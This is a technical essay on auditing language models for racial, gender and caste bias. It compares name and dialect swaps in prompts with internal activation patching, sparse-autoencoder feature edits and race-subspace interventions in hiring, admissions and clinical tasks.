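Rotating the positions matters because list order affects the result. The first candidate in the list gained 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect was 0.049 standard deviations, but the data can't establish which of the two effects is larger. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a much stronger order effect in the other direction. Their four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor therefore can't assume that models favour the top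 of the list when correcting for order.

### What else changes with the cue

Names can signal class and age as well as race, as surveys by Crabtree and colleagues and by Johfre showed. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names over membership in a minority organisation because they thought membership would convey even more besides race. These confounds also affect null results. If a model slightly favoured Black applicants but penalised applicants who seemed poor, the two effects could cancel out. A model may also fail to associate a name with the intended group. Vohra and Ravikiran did not measure how strongly their models made that association, and they acknowledge that their design cannot separate race from the class connotations of names.

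An average can also hide differences between individual names. Roy and colleagues gave the same résumés surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes or with other groups, and found no significant overall effect. But one model scored a résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, from the first group, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, from the second. Other pairs differed in the opposite direction. The researchers chose these examples after seeing the results, and two surnames can differ in more than caste, so the examples are not evidence of caste bias. They still matter for counterfactual fairness because Kusner's definition applies to each person, not to an average.

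Stating the group directly avoids the ambiguity of a name, but can trigger caution that a model learned in training. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), models refused more requests when users said they were Black, but refused almost none written in dialect. An auditor who uses explicit labels may therefore measure how a model responds to a mention of race and miss how it treats people whose race it can infer.

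Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels as demographic cues in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. For each question, they measured how much adding a cue shifted the model's answer, then correlated these shifts across questions. The shifts from different lists of names correlated at 0.99. Names and explicit labels for the same race correlated at 0.84, and dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49. On average, the same type of cue for Black and white users produced more similar shifts (0.98) than different types of cue for the same race (0.66).

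Part of this must come from the form of the cues, since rewriting a question in dialect changes far more words than adding a name. But the choice of cue also affected which group appeared to get more favourable legal advice from GPT-5.2. With some cues it was Black users, and with others it was white users. These results also complicate internal swaps, because if one internal representation of race governed the answers, we would expect different cues for the same race to produce more similar results.

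The rest of the prompt can matter as much as the cue. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, asked six small models how strongly they would recommend a job to candidates with explicit race labels. When the job advert used inclusive language, Black candidates averaged 8.45 out of 10 and white candidates 7.16. When it asked for qualities such as "seamless cultural fit", the averages were 6.25 and 6.16. Kitahara and Yamaguchi say the second kind of advert penalizes non-white candidates because those candidates' scores fell further, but white candidates still had the lowest average. The inclusive adverts explicitly welcomed candidates from underrepresented backgrounds, which arguably made the race label relevant to the recommendation.

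Rewording the instructions had no such effect in Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, although it first seemed to. Under one new wording, résumés with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with white names 3.43. But the gap was nearly identical under the original wording, because the schedule had accidentally assigned weaker résumés to the Black names. The gap disappeared when the researchers compared the names on the same résumés. An experiment that changes only names can still give misleading results if it doesn't distribute them evenly across stronger and weaker résumés.

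The form of a model's answer determines which differences an auditor can see. When Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé, one model's average score fell from 72 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. An auditor who recorded only shortlisting decisions would have missed a bias of the same size.

Finally, changing or deleting a name leaves other cues in the file, such as the colleges in Karvonen and Marks's résumés. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Models could identify ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details, using languages for ethnicity and hobbies and activities for gender. Without the languages, one model's F1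 score for ethnicity (1 is perfect) fell from 0.97 to 0.13.

Across 18 models, résumés with details typical of Chinese men did best most often, and those with Malay or Indian details tended to do worst. Some of these details may be relevant to the job, since a robotics club suggests technical interest. Tan and colleagues therefore also varied only the languages, and the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested. None of the adverts required a particular language, though an employer in Singapore may value Mandarin anyway.

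### What a text swap does well

A text swap doesn't require access to a model's internals, so Vohra and Ravikiran could audit the closed models GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with ordinary requests. An internal swap on these models would require the cooperation of the companies that run them. A text swap also works on the system an employer uses, including its instructions and output format. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated some decisions as function calls, the format in which a model passes a decision to other software, and again found no gap.

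The altered files are also inputs that a model could receive in practice. Someone named Lakisha Washington could submit the résumé, even if her combination of name, college and hobbies is unusual. Editing the activations, by contrast, may put the model in a state that no text would produce.

Swapping names measures a difference in what the model does, such as a lower rating, a rejected loan or a smaller share of $10,000. As in the résumé experiment, the only further argument needed is that the model responded to the group the name suggests, not to something else about the name. Editing the group representation inside the model may make this easier to show, but researchers also need evidence that the edit changed only the group.

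### Letting a model rewrite the text

Some researchers have tried to improve the text swap by changing more than one word. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues gave a language model online comments and instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". The model produced up to 16 rewrites of each comment. Software selected the most promising one, and human raters checked that it was fluent, no longer referred to the group, deserved the same toxicity label and kept enough of the original meaning.

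For comments about Islam, 62 percent of the model's selected rewrites passed. The pass rate was 33 percent when software deleted words on a list and 84.5 percent when it replaced them with Christian equivalents. Replacement did worse on other topics, where it was about as successful as the model. It worked poorly for transgender identity because a phrase like "cisgender athletes" still alludes to the subject. A model can also change several linked words at once. In one comment, it replaced headscarves with yarmulkes and "Muslim woman" with "Jewish man". The result reads naturally, but it changes the person's gender as well as their religion.

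Fryer and colleagues then ran the successful rewrites through a toxicity classifier. The average score fell by 0.15 for the model's rewrites and by 0.08 for word replacement. The researchers suggest more varied rewrites may expose associations that word replacement misses, but the larger drop may also reflect larger changes to the text. One rewrite replaced a question about the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with one about Democrats, Republicans and the Supreme Court, so the comparison was no longer between religions.

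*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAFFE, a testing framework that automates more of the process. Each test case specifies the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the model's settings and how similar two answers must be to pass. Writing down these conditions in advance makes an audit easier to repeat and criticise. A language model then writes pairs of prompts from a list of 1,508 stereotypes. The two prompts in each pair name different groups, and software measures how similar the answers are.

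The pass mark Parziale and colleagues set, a similarity of 0.9, is harder to defend. They compared three ways of measuring similarity. GPT-4o mini failed 75 percent of test cases under latent semantic analysis, which relies on words that occur together, but at most 6 percent under a measure based on the language model BERT. They chose latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most failures, but a measure can also flag more because it is oversensitive. Judging the 75 percent figure requires knowing how often two answers to the same prompt fall below 0.9.

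Some of the paired prompts also call for different answers. One pair asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and of straight men, and well-informed answers to the two would differ. Garg and colleagues tried to avoid such asymmetric cases. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that a difference in meaning is not always unfair and leave the final judgment to the human tester.

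## Patching gender in GPT-2 and in clinical vignettes

A text swap can show that a cue changed a model's answer, but not which parts of the model were responsible. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for those parts in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They combined 17 templates with 169 occupations to get 2,873 unfinished sentences, such as "The nurse said that", and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They then patched activations from one sentence into another to see which activations changed those probabilities. Later studies that swap internal activations build on this method.

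### Total, direct and indirect effects

Vig and colleagues borrowed their framework from causal inference, where a standard example is a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects their illness. The drug therefore affects the illness both directly and indirectly through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the text corresponds to the drug, and the mediator is some component inside the model.

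The outcome y is the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the pronoun that fits it, so y would be 1 for a model with no preference. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so y was 0.14. After "The man said that", "he" had a probability of 31.5 percent and "she" 2.4 percent, so y was 13.1.

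Let x₀ be the original sentence and x₁ the sentence with "man", and let z₀ and z₁ be the values that the component takes when the model reads each of them. The three effects for one sentence are

total effect = y(x₁, z₁) / y(x₀, z₀) − 1

direct effect = y(x₁, z₀) / y(x₀, z₀) − 1

indirect effect = y(x₀, z₁) / y(x₀, z₀) − 1

and Vig and colleagues average each over all sentences. For the nurse, the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. The other two effects need hybrid runs. To get the direct effect, the researchers change the word but hold the component at its old value. To get the indirect effect, they leave the sentence alone and patch in the component's new value. With made-up numbers:

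| Sentence | Component's value comes from | y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.2 | |
| man | man | 2.0 | total: 9 |
| man | nurse | 1.4 | direct: 6 |
| nurse | man | 0.8 | indirect: 3 |

Here the direct and indirect effects add up to the total because changing the component adds 0.6 to y whichever sentence the model reads. If patching the component into the nurse sentence had raised y only to 0.4, the indirect effect would be 1, and 2 of the total effect of 9 would appear only when the word and the component changed together.

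The total effect of 92.6 partly reflects correct English, because "he" is the right pronoun after "The man said that". A large total effect in this experiment is therefore not a measure of unfairness. The bias is in the starting value of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" also removes the occupation from the sentence, so the patched activations differ in more than gender.

### How concentrated the effect was

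To study attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between token positions, the researchers used longer sentences. For one that began "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", they compared "was caring" with "was screaming" as continuations. Patching 10 of the 144 heads in the smallest standard GPT-2, chosen one at a time for the largest gain, had as much effect as patching all of them. The first six chosen were all in layers 4 and 5.

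The pattern was similar for neurons, the single numbers that make up an activation. Patching about 4 percent of them at the position of the occupation word matched the effect of patching all of them there. Many of the remaining neurons reduced the effect, so a small set can match the total even when the rest also have an influence. The effect also depended on combinations of neurons. Patching them one at a time and adding up the results gave an effect of 4.0, against 112.3 for patching them all together, so testing only single neurons would have missed nearly all of the effect.

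More than half of the neurons in that 4 percent came from the first layer and the word embeddings, which are the model's initial numbers for each word. This is partly expected, because replacing all the input numbers for "nurse" with those for "man" is the same as replacing the word. Vig and colleagues point out that patching every neuron at that position gives the total effect by definition. An internal swap therefore differs from a text swap only if it leaves some of the numbers unchanged, and the fewer it changes, the more likely it is to miss some of what the model uses.

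### What each swap measures

A text swap measures the total effect of a cue by every route through the model. An internal swap is meant to measure the indirect effect, with the group representation as the mediator. "Direct" has a narrower meaning here than in the legal test for discrimination, where it covers every effect that does not pass through the applicant's qualifications. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) also lists spurious effects, which arise from confounders such as birthplace. These don't affect either swap, because the auditor sets the cue or the representation.

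Suppose a model gives Lakisha Washington's loan file a 0.40 probability of "Bad". The auditor can make three more runs and subtract, as *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) does for each layer of a model:

| Name in the file | Group representation | Probability of "Bad" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakisha | Black | 0.40 | |
| Emily | white | 0.30 | −0.10 (text swap) |
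| Lakisha | white | 0.33 | −0.07 (internal swap) |
| Emily | Black | 0.37 | −0.03 (direct effect) |

In this invented case, 0.07 of the difference passes through the edited representation. The other 0.03 could come from the name's associations with class or age, from the way the tokenizer splits the name, or from information about race that the edit missed. The auditor cannot determine which from these four numbers.

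The text swap and the internal swap should have the same effect if the cue affects the decision only through the group representation and the edit replaces all of that representation. The new value must also be one that a real change of cue would have produced, and the name still in the file must not restore the old value in later layers. These are strong assumptions, and agreement between the swaps does not prove them. An edit that misses part of the race representation but also shifts the representation of class could match the text swap's effect by accident. A larger effect from the internal swap suggests that the edit was too strong, that it changed something besides the group representation, or that the cue also has a direct effect in the opposite direction.

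### Male and female patients

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied patching to medicine. They asked an open model, OLMo-7B-Instruct, to write vignettes, short descriptions of an invented patient with a given condition. In these vignettes, 98 percent of sarcoidosis patients and 94 percent of multiple sclerosis patients were female, compared with about 64 and 76 percent in US studies.

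The researchers ran the model on the sentence "The patient is Male" and recorded the activation of the MLP, the part of each layer that processes every token position separately, at the word "Male". They patched it into the vignette prompt at one layer and one position at a time, and scored each patch by how much of the possible increase in the probability of "Male" it achieved:

score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

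where p is the probability before the patch and p* the probability after it. A patch that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5. The scores peaked at layer 18, at the last token of the disease's name.

At its original size, the patch did not change the patients' gender. At twice that size, it made every patient with either disease male, so changing the model's answer took a stronger activation than the word "Male" had produced in the source sentence. An unscaled activation from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, raised the share of female patients from 8 to 96 percent when the researchers patched it into a prompt about colon cancer. An activation from "prostate", scaled up fivefold, changed the pronoun in 25 of 26 sentences such as "The nurse was fired because she", so the model seems to use some of the same gender information in medical and non-medical text.

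The patch may have changed more than gender. In the published example, Ms. Sarah Johnson, aged 42 and white, becomes Mr. John Smith, aged 45, with a birthplace listed and no race. Ahsan and colleagues consider the rest of the vignette essentially unaltered. Because the model samples its words at random, two runs without the patch might have differed as much. The researchers checked the quality of the text by its perplexity, which measures how well another model predicts it. Perplexity would reveal garbled sentences, but not a systematic change in the patients' age or race.

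A second experiment, closer to an audit, used 1,000 hospital notes about women with anxiety. The researchers replaced words such as "she" with "patient" and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. They then patched in "Male" or "Female", or "Black" or "white", at the last token of the prompt and compared the share of "yes" answers. Separately, they stated the group in the prompt.

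| Difference in "yes" answers, percentage points | Patched | Stated in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Female minus male | 3.5 ± 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Black minus white | 8.25 ± 5.8 | 4.3 |

The two methods agree closely for gender. For race, the patched difference is about twice as large, but it varied so much across the four wordings of the question that the gap between the methods may not be meaningful. This patch also replaced the whole residual stream at that position, including any information about the patient's history stored there. Later layers still had access to the notes at other positions, and both groups lost the same information, so the effect of that loss should partly cancel when the groups are compared.

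The researchers also asked for a ranked list of possible diagnoses 500 times per group. Patching gender moved the correct diagnosis by 0.24 places on average, and patching race moved it by 0.08. Both differences were statistically significant, but each came from a single case.

### Race is harder to locate

OLMo made 69 percent of sarcoidosis patients Black and 74 percent of hepatitis B patients Asian, compared with about 38 and 21 percent in US data. Patching worked less well for race than for gender. Patches at layer 4 and at layers 18 to 20 affected race, but no single layer changed it as reliably as layer 18 had changed gender. Patching up to eleven neighbouring layers at once worked better, which suggests that the model spreads information about race across more layers than it does for gender.

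Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found a similar spread in three other models. They searched for neurons linked to race using sentences from clinical notes that either stated race or hinted at it, for example by mentioning a Spanish interpreter. They found partly different neurons for the two kinds of sentence. Those for stated race corresponded to words like "Asian" or "African", and those for hints corresponded to countries and languages. An edit based on explicit labels could therefore miss part of what a model infers from indirect cues.

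Hu and colleagues then asked the models to guess patients' race from the hints. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 white patients as Asian. Reversing and amplifying the neurons for stated race removed this error, while editing the neurons for hints removed only part of it. At the highest editing strength, one model failed to name a race in 63 percent of cases. The experiment shows that these neurons affect explicit guesses about race, but the researchers did not test whether they affect diagnosis or treatment.

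### A feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, tried a more precise tool than patching, the sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, which had about 16,000 features in their study. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, so an auditor could edit race without copying everything else in an activation.

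In two of Google's Gemma-2 models, the feature that best predicted whether a hospital note concerned a Black or a white patient responded to "African American", but also to cocaine, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Ahsan and Wallace strengthened this feature and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race as a reason.

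These numbers are striking but hard to interpret as an effect of race. The feature also responds to violence, so strengthening it may have made the patient seem violent as well as Black. Ahsan and Wallace also chose the strength that gave the most "yes" answers relative to the loss in text quality, so actually changing a patient's stated race might have had a far smaller effect.

Removing the feature reduced the share of Black patients in vignettes about cocaine abuse from 88 to 46 percent, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64 percent. In five more realistic tests, three using hospital notes and two using written cases of patients in pain, an instruction worked better than removing features. Stating that a patient was Black or white shifted the models' preference between "yes" and "no" in all five tests. Removing every race feature the researchers had found left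 this shift unchanged in three tests and barely reduced it in the other two, while a plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced it in four.

The text swap had a total effect on the model's output, but almost none of it passed through the features that Ahsan and Wallace edited. They suggest that a model may mix race with clinical concepts more thoroughly in realistic tasks. An auditor who had run only the internal edit might have concluded that race did not matter.

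### When the answer should depend on sex

Doctors diagnose depression more often in women than in men, so a model that rates women's risk 3.5 points higher might be repeating a stereotype or using a real difference. Requiring the same answer for both sexes would remove the difference without establishing which it is, and in medicine that would often be a mistake. A model that made half of its multiple sclerosis patients male would treat the sexes equally but misrepresent the disease. If women are 76 percent of real patients and 94 percent of the model's, only the extra 18 points are unwarranted. Removing the race feature raises the same problem. Ahsan and Wallace count a lower share of Black patients in the vignettes as better, but uterine fibroids are more common in Black women, so the share could also fall too far.

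Whether an effect of gender is warranted depends on the task as well as the disease. Ahsan and Wallace asked their models to find evidence of a condition in one patient's history. For that task, how common the condition is in the patient's group should not replace the evidence in the notes. Similarly, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked whether discharge summaries showed that a patient had any of 16 diseases, such as diabetes. The answer is in the record, so the patient's gender should not change it. Yet changing one gender word changed between 9.7 and 53.5 percent of answers, depending on the disease. However, the researchers put this word in the prompt and did not edit the summary, so in one of the two versions it may have contradicted the summary's pronouns.

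An auditor should therefore decide, before running the model, which cases ought to be invariant. Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* by writing 50 cases in which, according to clinical guidelines, sex should not affect the initial diagnosis. Four models named different sets of five likely diagnoses for the male and female versions of 58 to 78 percent of the cases. But the study did not compare two sets of lists for the same sex, which might also have differed. The overlap between the male and female lists fell when the researchers made the models' sampling more random, so some of the difference is probably noise.

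Young and Matthews (2026) measured this noise in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They varied race and sex in cases of patients in pain, gave the cases to 17 models in 24 configurations, and compared the results for each patient with those for a white man with the same case and random seed. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. Ratings of pain differed by less than one point out of ten, but the evidence on opioids was weaker, and their first study could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. They also cite an earlier finding that one clinical model changed its decisions about controlled substances in 17.9 percent of repeated, identical requests, so a text swap that changed 15 percent of that model's decisions would not be evidence of bias.

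A good test also needs cases in which sex should matter, since a model that always ignored sex would pass every case in which it shouldn't. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, found that 32 of 37 earlier fairness benchmarks rewarded models for treating groups identically. In half of the 16,000 questions in their own benchmark, the right answer distinguishes between groups. For example, a synagogue may consider religion when it hires an executive director. They also separate questions of fact, such as how much more often women get multiple sclerosis, from questions of value, such as whether sex should affect who receives a scarce treatment. An auditor has to defend her answers to questions of value.

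*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models often fail such questions because they fall back on equal treatment when a question is complicated. Ten models did better when asked to identify any relevant difference before deciding. An auditor can follow the same order, but she should rely on clinicians and published guidelines to identify the differences, not on the model under audit. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models for Healthcare* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B judged the patient's gender relevant in none, a third or half of the neurology cases, depending on whether the researchers had told the model that it was female, male or neither.

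Cases in which sex should matter can also be used to check whether an internal swap worked. If a woman of childbearing age has sudden abdominal pain, ectopic pregnancy belongs on the list of possible diagnoses, and it should disappear when the auditor changes the model's representation of her sex to male. If it stays on the list, the edit has not changed the information the model uses for diagnosis, and unchanged answers in the other cases are not evidence of fairness.

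## Race subspaces in admissions and hiring decisions

Patching can copy more than a person's group membership. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) tried to copy only race. They searched two small models for a race subspace, a set of directions in the activations that together encode an applicant's race, and swapped the values along those directions between applicants. This is the closest any published experiment has come to swapping race inside a model.

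### The applicants and the bias

In the admissions task, a model reads a short profile and answers "Yes" or "No". The profile contains a name, one of 20 US universities, a GPA between 1.0 and 4.0, up to eight campus clubs and up to three strong recommendation letters. In the hiring task, the profile instead lists a name, one of 40 jobs, years of experience, highest degree and referrals from employees. Nguyen and Tan drew all these values at random, so qualifications do not differ systematically between races, and only the name indicates race. They took 100 first names each for white, Black and Latino applicants from an earlier study and asked GPT-4 for 100 Asian names, such as Li Wei and Haruto.

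Nguyen and Tan tested Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. They looked for prompts under which these models treated the races differently, in order to study how a bias works. Their results therefore don't show how biased such models usually are. The models also performed the task poorly. The main admissions prompt gave the university's acceptance rate as 1 percent, but Gemma accepted more than half of the applicants.

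According to the abstract, Gemma admitted 26 percent more white than Black applicants, and LLaMA hired 60 percent more Asian than white applicants. These are relative differences, and the acceptance rates themselves differed by about 15 percentage points for Gemma and more than 25 for LLaMA.

Nguyen and Tan's main measure, BiasScore, compares decisions on identical qualifications. For each profile, they record the decision under a name from each of the four races, with 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and take the standard deviation σ of the four numbers. They then average over all N profiles:

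BiasScore = 100 × (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_N) / N

If a model accepts a profile under the Asian and white names and rejects it under the Black and Latino ones, σ is 0.5. If it rejects the profile under only one of the four names, σ is 0.43, and if it gives the same answer under all four, σ is 0. The score is 100 times the average σ, so four profiles with σ values of 0.5, 0.43, 0 and 0 would score about 23. Gemma's score of 13.54 in admissions means that the name changed the answer for 27 to 31 percent of profiles.

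The score doesn't measure which race benefits, and a model that reacted to individual names regardless of race would also score above zero. A model that rejects everyone scores zero, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that one of Nguyen and Tan's fairness prompts worked. Telling Gemma not to discriminate by race, gender or religion raised its admissions score by 45 percent, to 19.60, and lowered the acceptance rate by 25 points. Adding that discrimination is illegal and unethical raised the score to 23.07. A sentence opposing affirmative action brought it down to zero, but only because Gemma then rejected every applicant. LLaMA tended to accept nearly everyone instead. Ahsan and Wallace had more success with instructions on hospital notes, so the failure here may be specific to these models and prompts.

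### Searching for the subspace

The search method is distributed alignment search. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) developed it to test whether a neural network follows the steps of a simpler algorithm. Nobody has a simple algorithm for Gemma's admissions decisions, so Nguyen and Tan used Gemma's own answers instead.

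Each training example pairs a target applicant with a source applicant. In one pair, the target is Scott, who applies to Harvard with a GPA of 3.46, eight clubs and two letters. The source is Deandre, who applies to Northwestern with a GPA of 1.61, no clubs and one letter. Gemma accepts Scott, but it answers "No" when the researchers put Deandre's name on Scott's file. That "No" becomes the correct answer for the pair.

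Next, they run the two original files and record the activations at the same layer and token position, H(t) for the target and H(s) for the source. They replace the target's activation with

H(t)′ = P⊥H(t) + P H(s)

where P projects an activation onto the candidate subspace and P⊥ projects it onto everything at right angles to that subspace. With a single direction, this is the swap from the two-dimensional example earlier. If the subspace carried only race, the edited activation would combine Scott's grades with Deandre's race.

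Training adjusts the subspace S while the model's weights stay fixed. The objective is to minimise, over all pairs,

Σ CE(answer to the target's file with the source's name, answer after swapping S)

Here CE is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the edited model gives the correct answer a lower probability.

Nguyen and Tan used 2,000 pairs to find Gemma's admissions subspace and 4,860 others to test it. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of test pairs in which swapping the subspace gives the same answer as changing the name. They balanced the pairs so that the new name changed the answer about half of the time. An edit with no effect would therefore score around 50 percent. Gemma's best accuracy was 85 percent in admissions, at layer 10 of 18, and 84 percent in hiring, at layer 12. LLaMA's best accuracy was 72 percent.

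All these results come from the final token of the prompt. At the last token of the name, Gemma's accuracy reached only 66 percent, probably because names of different lengths misalign the token positions. In Gemma's admissions decisions for each of the 20 universities, swapping the subspace worked better than swapping the whole activation. Swapping the whole activation would transfer Deandre's grades along with his race, so this result suggests that the subspace leaves out at least some of the source's qualifications.

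### Making race the same for everyone

To reduce the bias, Nguyen and Tan neutralised the subspace. They either gave every applicant the average value over all races or projected the subspace out. As controls, they averaged the whole activation or projected out a random subspace of the same size. For Gemma's admissions decisions, the results were:

| Edit | BiasScore | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
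|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 58.0% | 49.8% | 51.8% | 62.0% |
| Average the race subspace | 5.75 | 59.5% | 62.8% | 61.8% | 57.5% |
| Project out the race subspace | 2.60 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 64.5% | 62.3% |
| Average the whole activation | 11.94 | 56.5% | 48.0% | 52.5% | 61.3% |
| Project out a random subspace | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In admissions, averaging race cut the score by 57 percent, but it overshot slightly and left white applicants with the lowest acceptance rate. In hiring, it reduced the score from 8.55 to 5.31. Projecting out the race subspace worked better than averaging in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone.

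The controls do not show that only the race subspace can reduce the bias. Projecting out a random subspace removes about a quarter of the activation's dimensions, and the resulting rejections show that this broke the model. A better placebo edit would average applicants within a random subspace of the same size, which Nguyen and Tan did not try.

Averaging the whole activation still left white applicants 13 points ahead of Black applicants, which is also puzzling. The whole activation includes the race subspace, so one would expect averaging it to shrink the gap at least as much as averaging the race subspace alone. Later layers may have retrieved information about the names again from earlier in the prompt, but they could have done the same after race averaging.

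For LLaMA, averaging race lowered the admissions score from 14.20 to 9.58 but raised the hiring score from 26.79 to 37.84. The acceptance rate fell from 83 to 20 percent for Asian applicants and rose from 50 to 85 percent for white applicants. A 33-point gap favoring Asian applicants became a 65-point gap favoring white applicants, although making race the same for everyone should have shrunk the gap. Either the edit changed more than race, or a second representation of race affected the decision in the opposite direction.

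### Other tasks and other prompts

Nguyen and Tan then trained a subspace in one setting and averaged it in another. The table compares the results for Gemma with those for the more successful of the two controls.

| Trained on | Applied to | BiasScore before | After averaging race | Best control | Change in acceptance after averaging race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | Hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | 3.95 | +4 points |
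| Hiring | Admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | 10.87 | +0.4 points |
| Free text | List | 9.50 | 3.11 | 6.52 | −37 points |
| List | Free text | 10.94 | 6.44 | 7.31 | +2 points |
| Names | Stated race | 22.32 | 4.83 | 5.05 | +21 points |
| Stated race | Names | 12.04 | 4.41 | 17.36 | +12 points |

Projecting out the admissions subspace in hiring reduced the score by 63 percent, but projecting out a random subspace reduced it almost as much. This time, the random projection left Gemma accepting 70 to 72 percent of every group. The unedited admissions scores in these experiments ranged from 10.94 to 13.54, so a difference of about one point may be noise.

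Swapping also transferred less well than averaging. When the researchers swapped the hiring subspace between admissions applicants, it scored close to chance, even though averaging it reduced bias in admissions. Nguyen and Tan explain that disturbing part of the race representation is enough to narrow a gap, but a swap has to supply the right value. Reducing bias in one task with the other task's subspace is therefore weak evidence that the two share a representation of race.

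When the researchers presented the profile as a bulleted list, the score fell to 3.11 only because Gemma rejected 96 percent of applicants. They call the format change seemingly innocuous, but the list prompt also gave the university's acceptance rate as 20 percent instead of 1 percent. Transfer from the list to free text worked better.

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) found a similar asymmetry in multiple-choice questions. They trained a subspace for the position of the correct option on questions with lettered options. When only the source question used digits as labels, the swap moved the answer to the intended position in 92 to 96 percent of cases. When only the target used digits, it did so in 45 to 49 percent, although the model answered such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. They conclude that the model does not rely on that subspace alone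 when the labels are digits. An auditor whose edit has no effect on a new prompt therefore can't conclude that race has no effect there. However, the midpoint edits of Karvonen and Marks transferred better between prompts.

Gemma favoured white applicants when names signalled race, but favoured Black applicants when the prompts replaced the name with a sentence such as "They are also Black". With these explicit statements, Gemma accepted 57 percent of Black applicants and 19 percent of white ones. Tonneau and colleagues saw a similar reversal in legal advice when they changed the cue. The subspace trained on names reduced the bias in favour of Black applicants, but no more than averaging the whole activation did.

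### Why the swap copies the name's other effects

The subspace is trained to reproduce the effect of a new name on the decision, whatever causes that effect. Suppose changing an applicant's name from Scott to Deandre lowers his chance of admission by 10 points, 6 because Gemma infers that he is Black and 4 because it infers that he is poor. If it takes a drop of at least 8 points to turn "Yes" into "No", an edit that changed only race would leave the answer at "Yes", and training would count this as an error. Including class in the subspace would correct it. At 100 percent accuracy, the internal swap would give the same answers as the text swap, including any effects of class or age. An internal swap trained this way therefore cannot by itself isolate the effect of race better than changing the name does.

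The names in some pairs differ in gender as well as race. In one of the two published examples, the target is Gustavo and the source is Mei. This probably happens often, because the name lists contain equal numbers of men and women.

Each pair also supplies only one "Yes" or "No", so training does not require the subspace to distinguish between four races. The subspace could match these answers by encoding how favourable an impression the name makes. This is more likely at the final token, where Gemma is already computing its decision. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that steering an "expertise" direction at the last token changed hiring rates in every model tested. Expertise scores also differed between demographic groups, even when hiring rates did not differ significantly. A subspace for perceived competence could therefore change the model's decisions in Nguyen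 and Tan's experiments without representing race.

Geiger and colleagues had already studied a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, and found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". Swapping this subspace changed the model's judgment of that relation with 100 percent accuracy. But they could split the subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so the model had stored the words rather than the relation between them. A race subspace might similarly contain names. One check would be to swap it between two Black applicants, such as Deandre and Jalen, which should hardly affect the decision if the subspace carries only race.

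The size of the subspaces adds to the problem. Nguyen and Tan chose a subspace with 500 of 2,048 dimensions for Gemma and one with 1,000 of 3,072 for LLaMA because those sizes reduced bias best. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, found that larger subspaces generally changed the intended property more reliably but also changed other properties more often. A large search space can even make a method appear to succeed when there is nothing to find. Geiger and colleagues raised interchange accuracy on an untrained network by making its layers much larger. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained language models using unrestricted nonlinear maps instead of projections.

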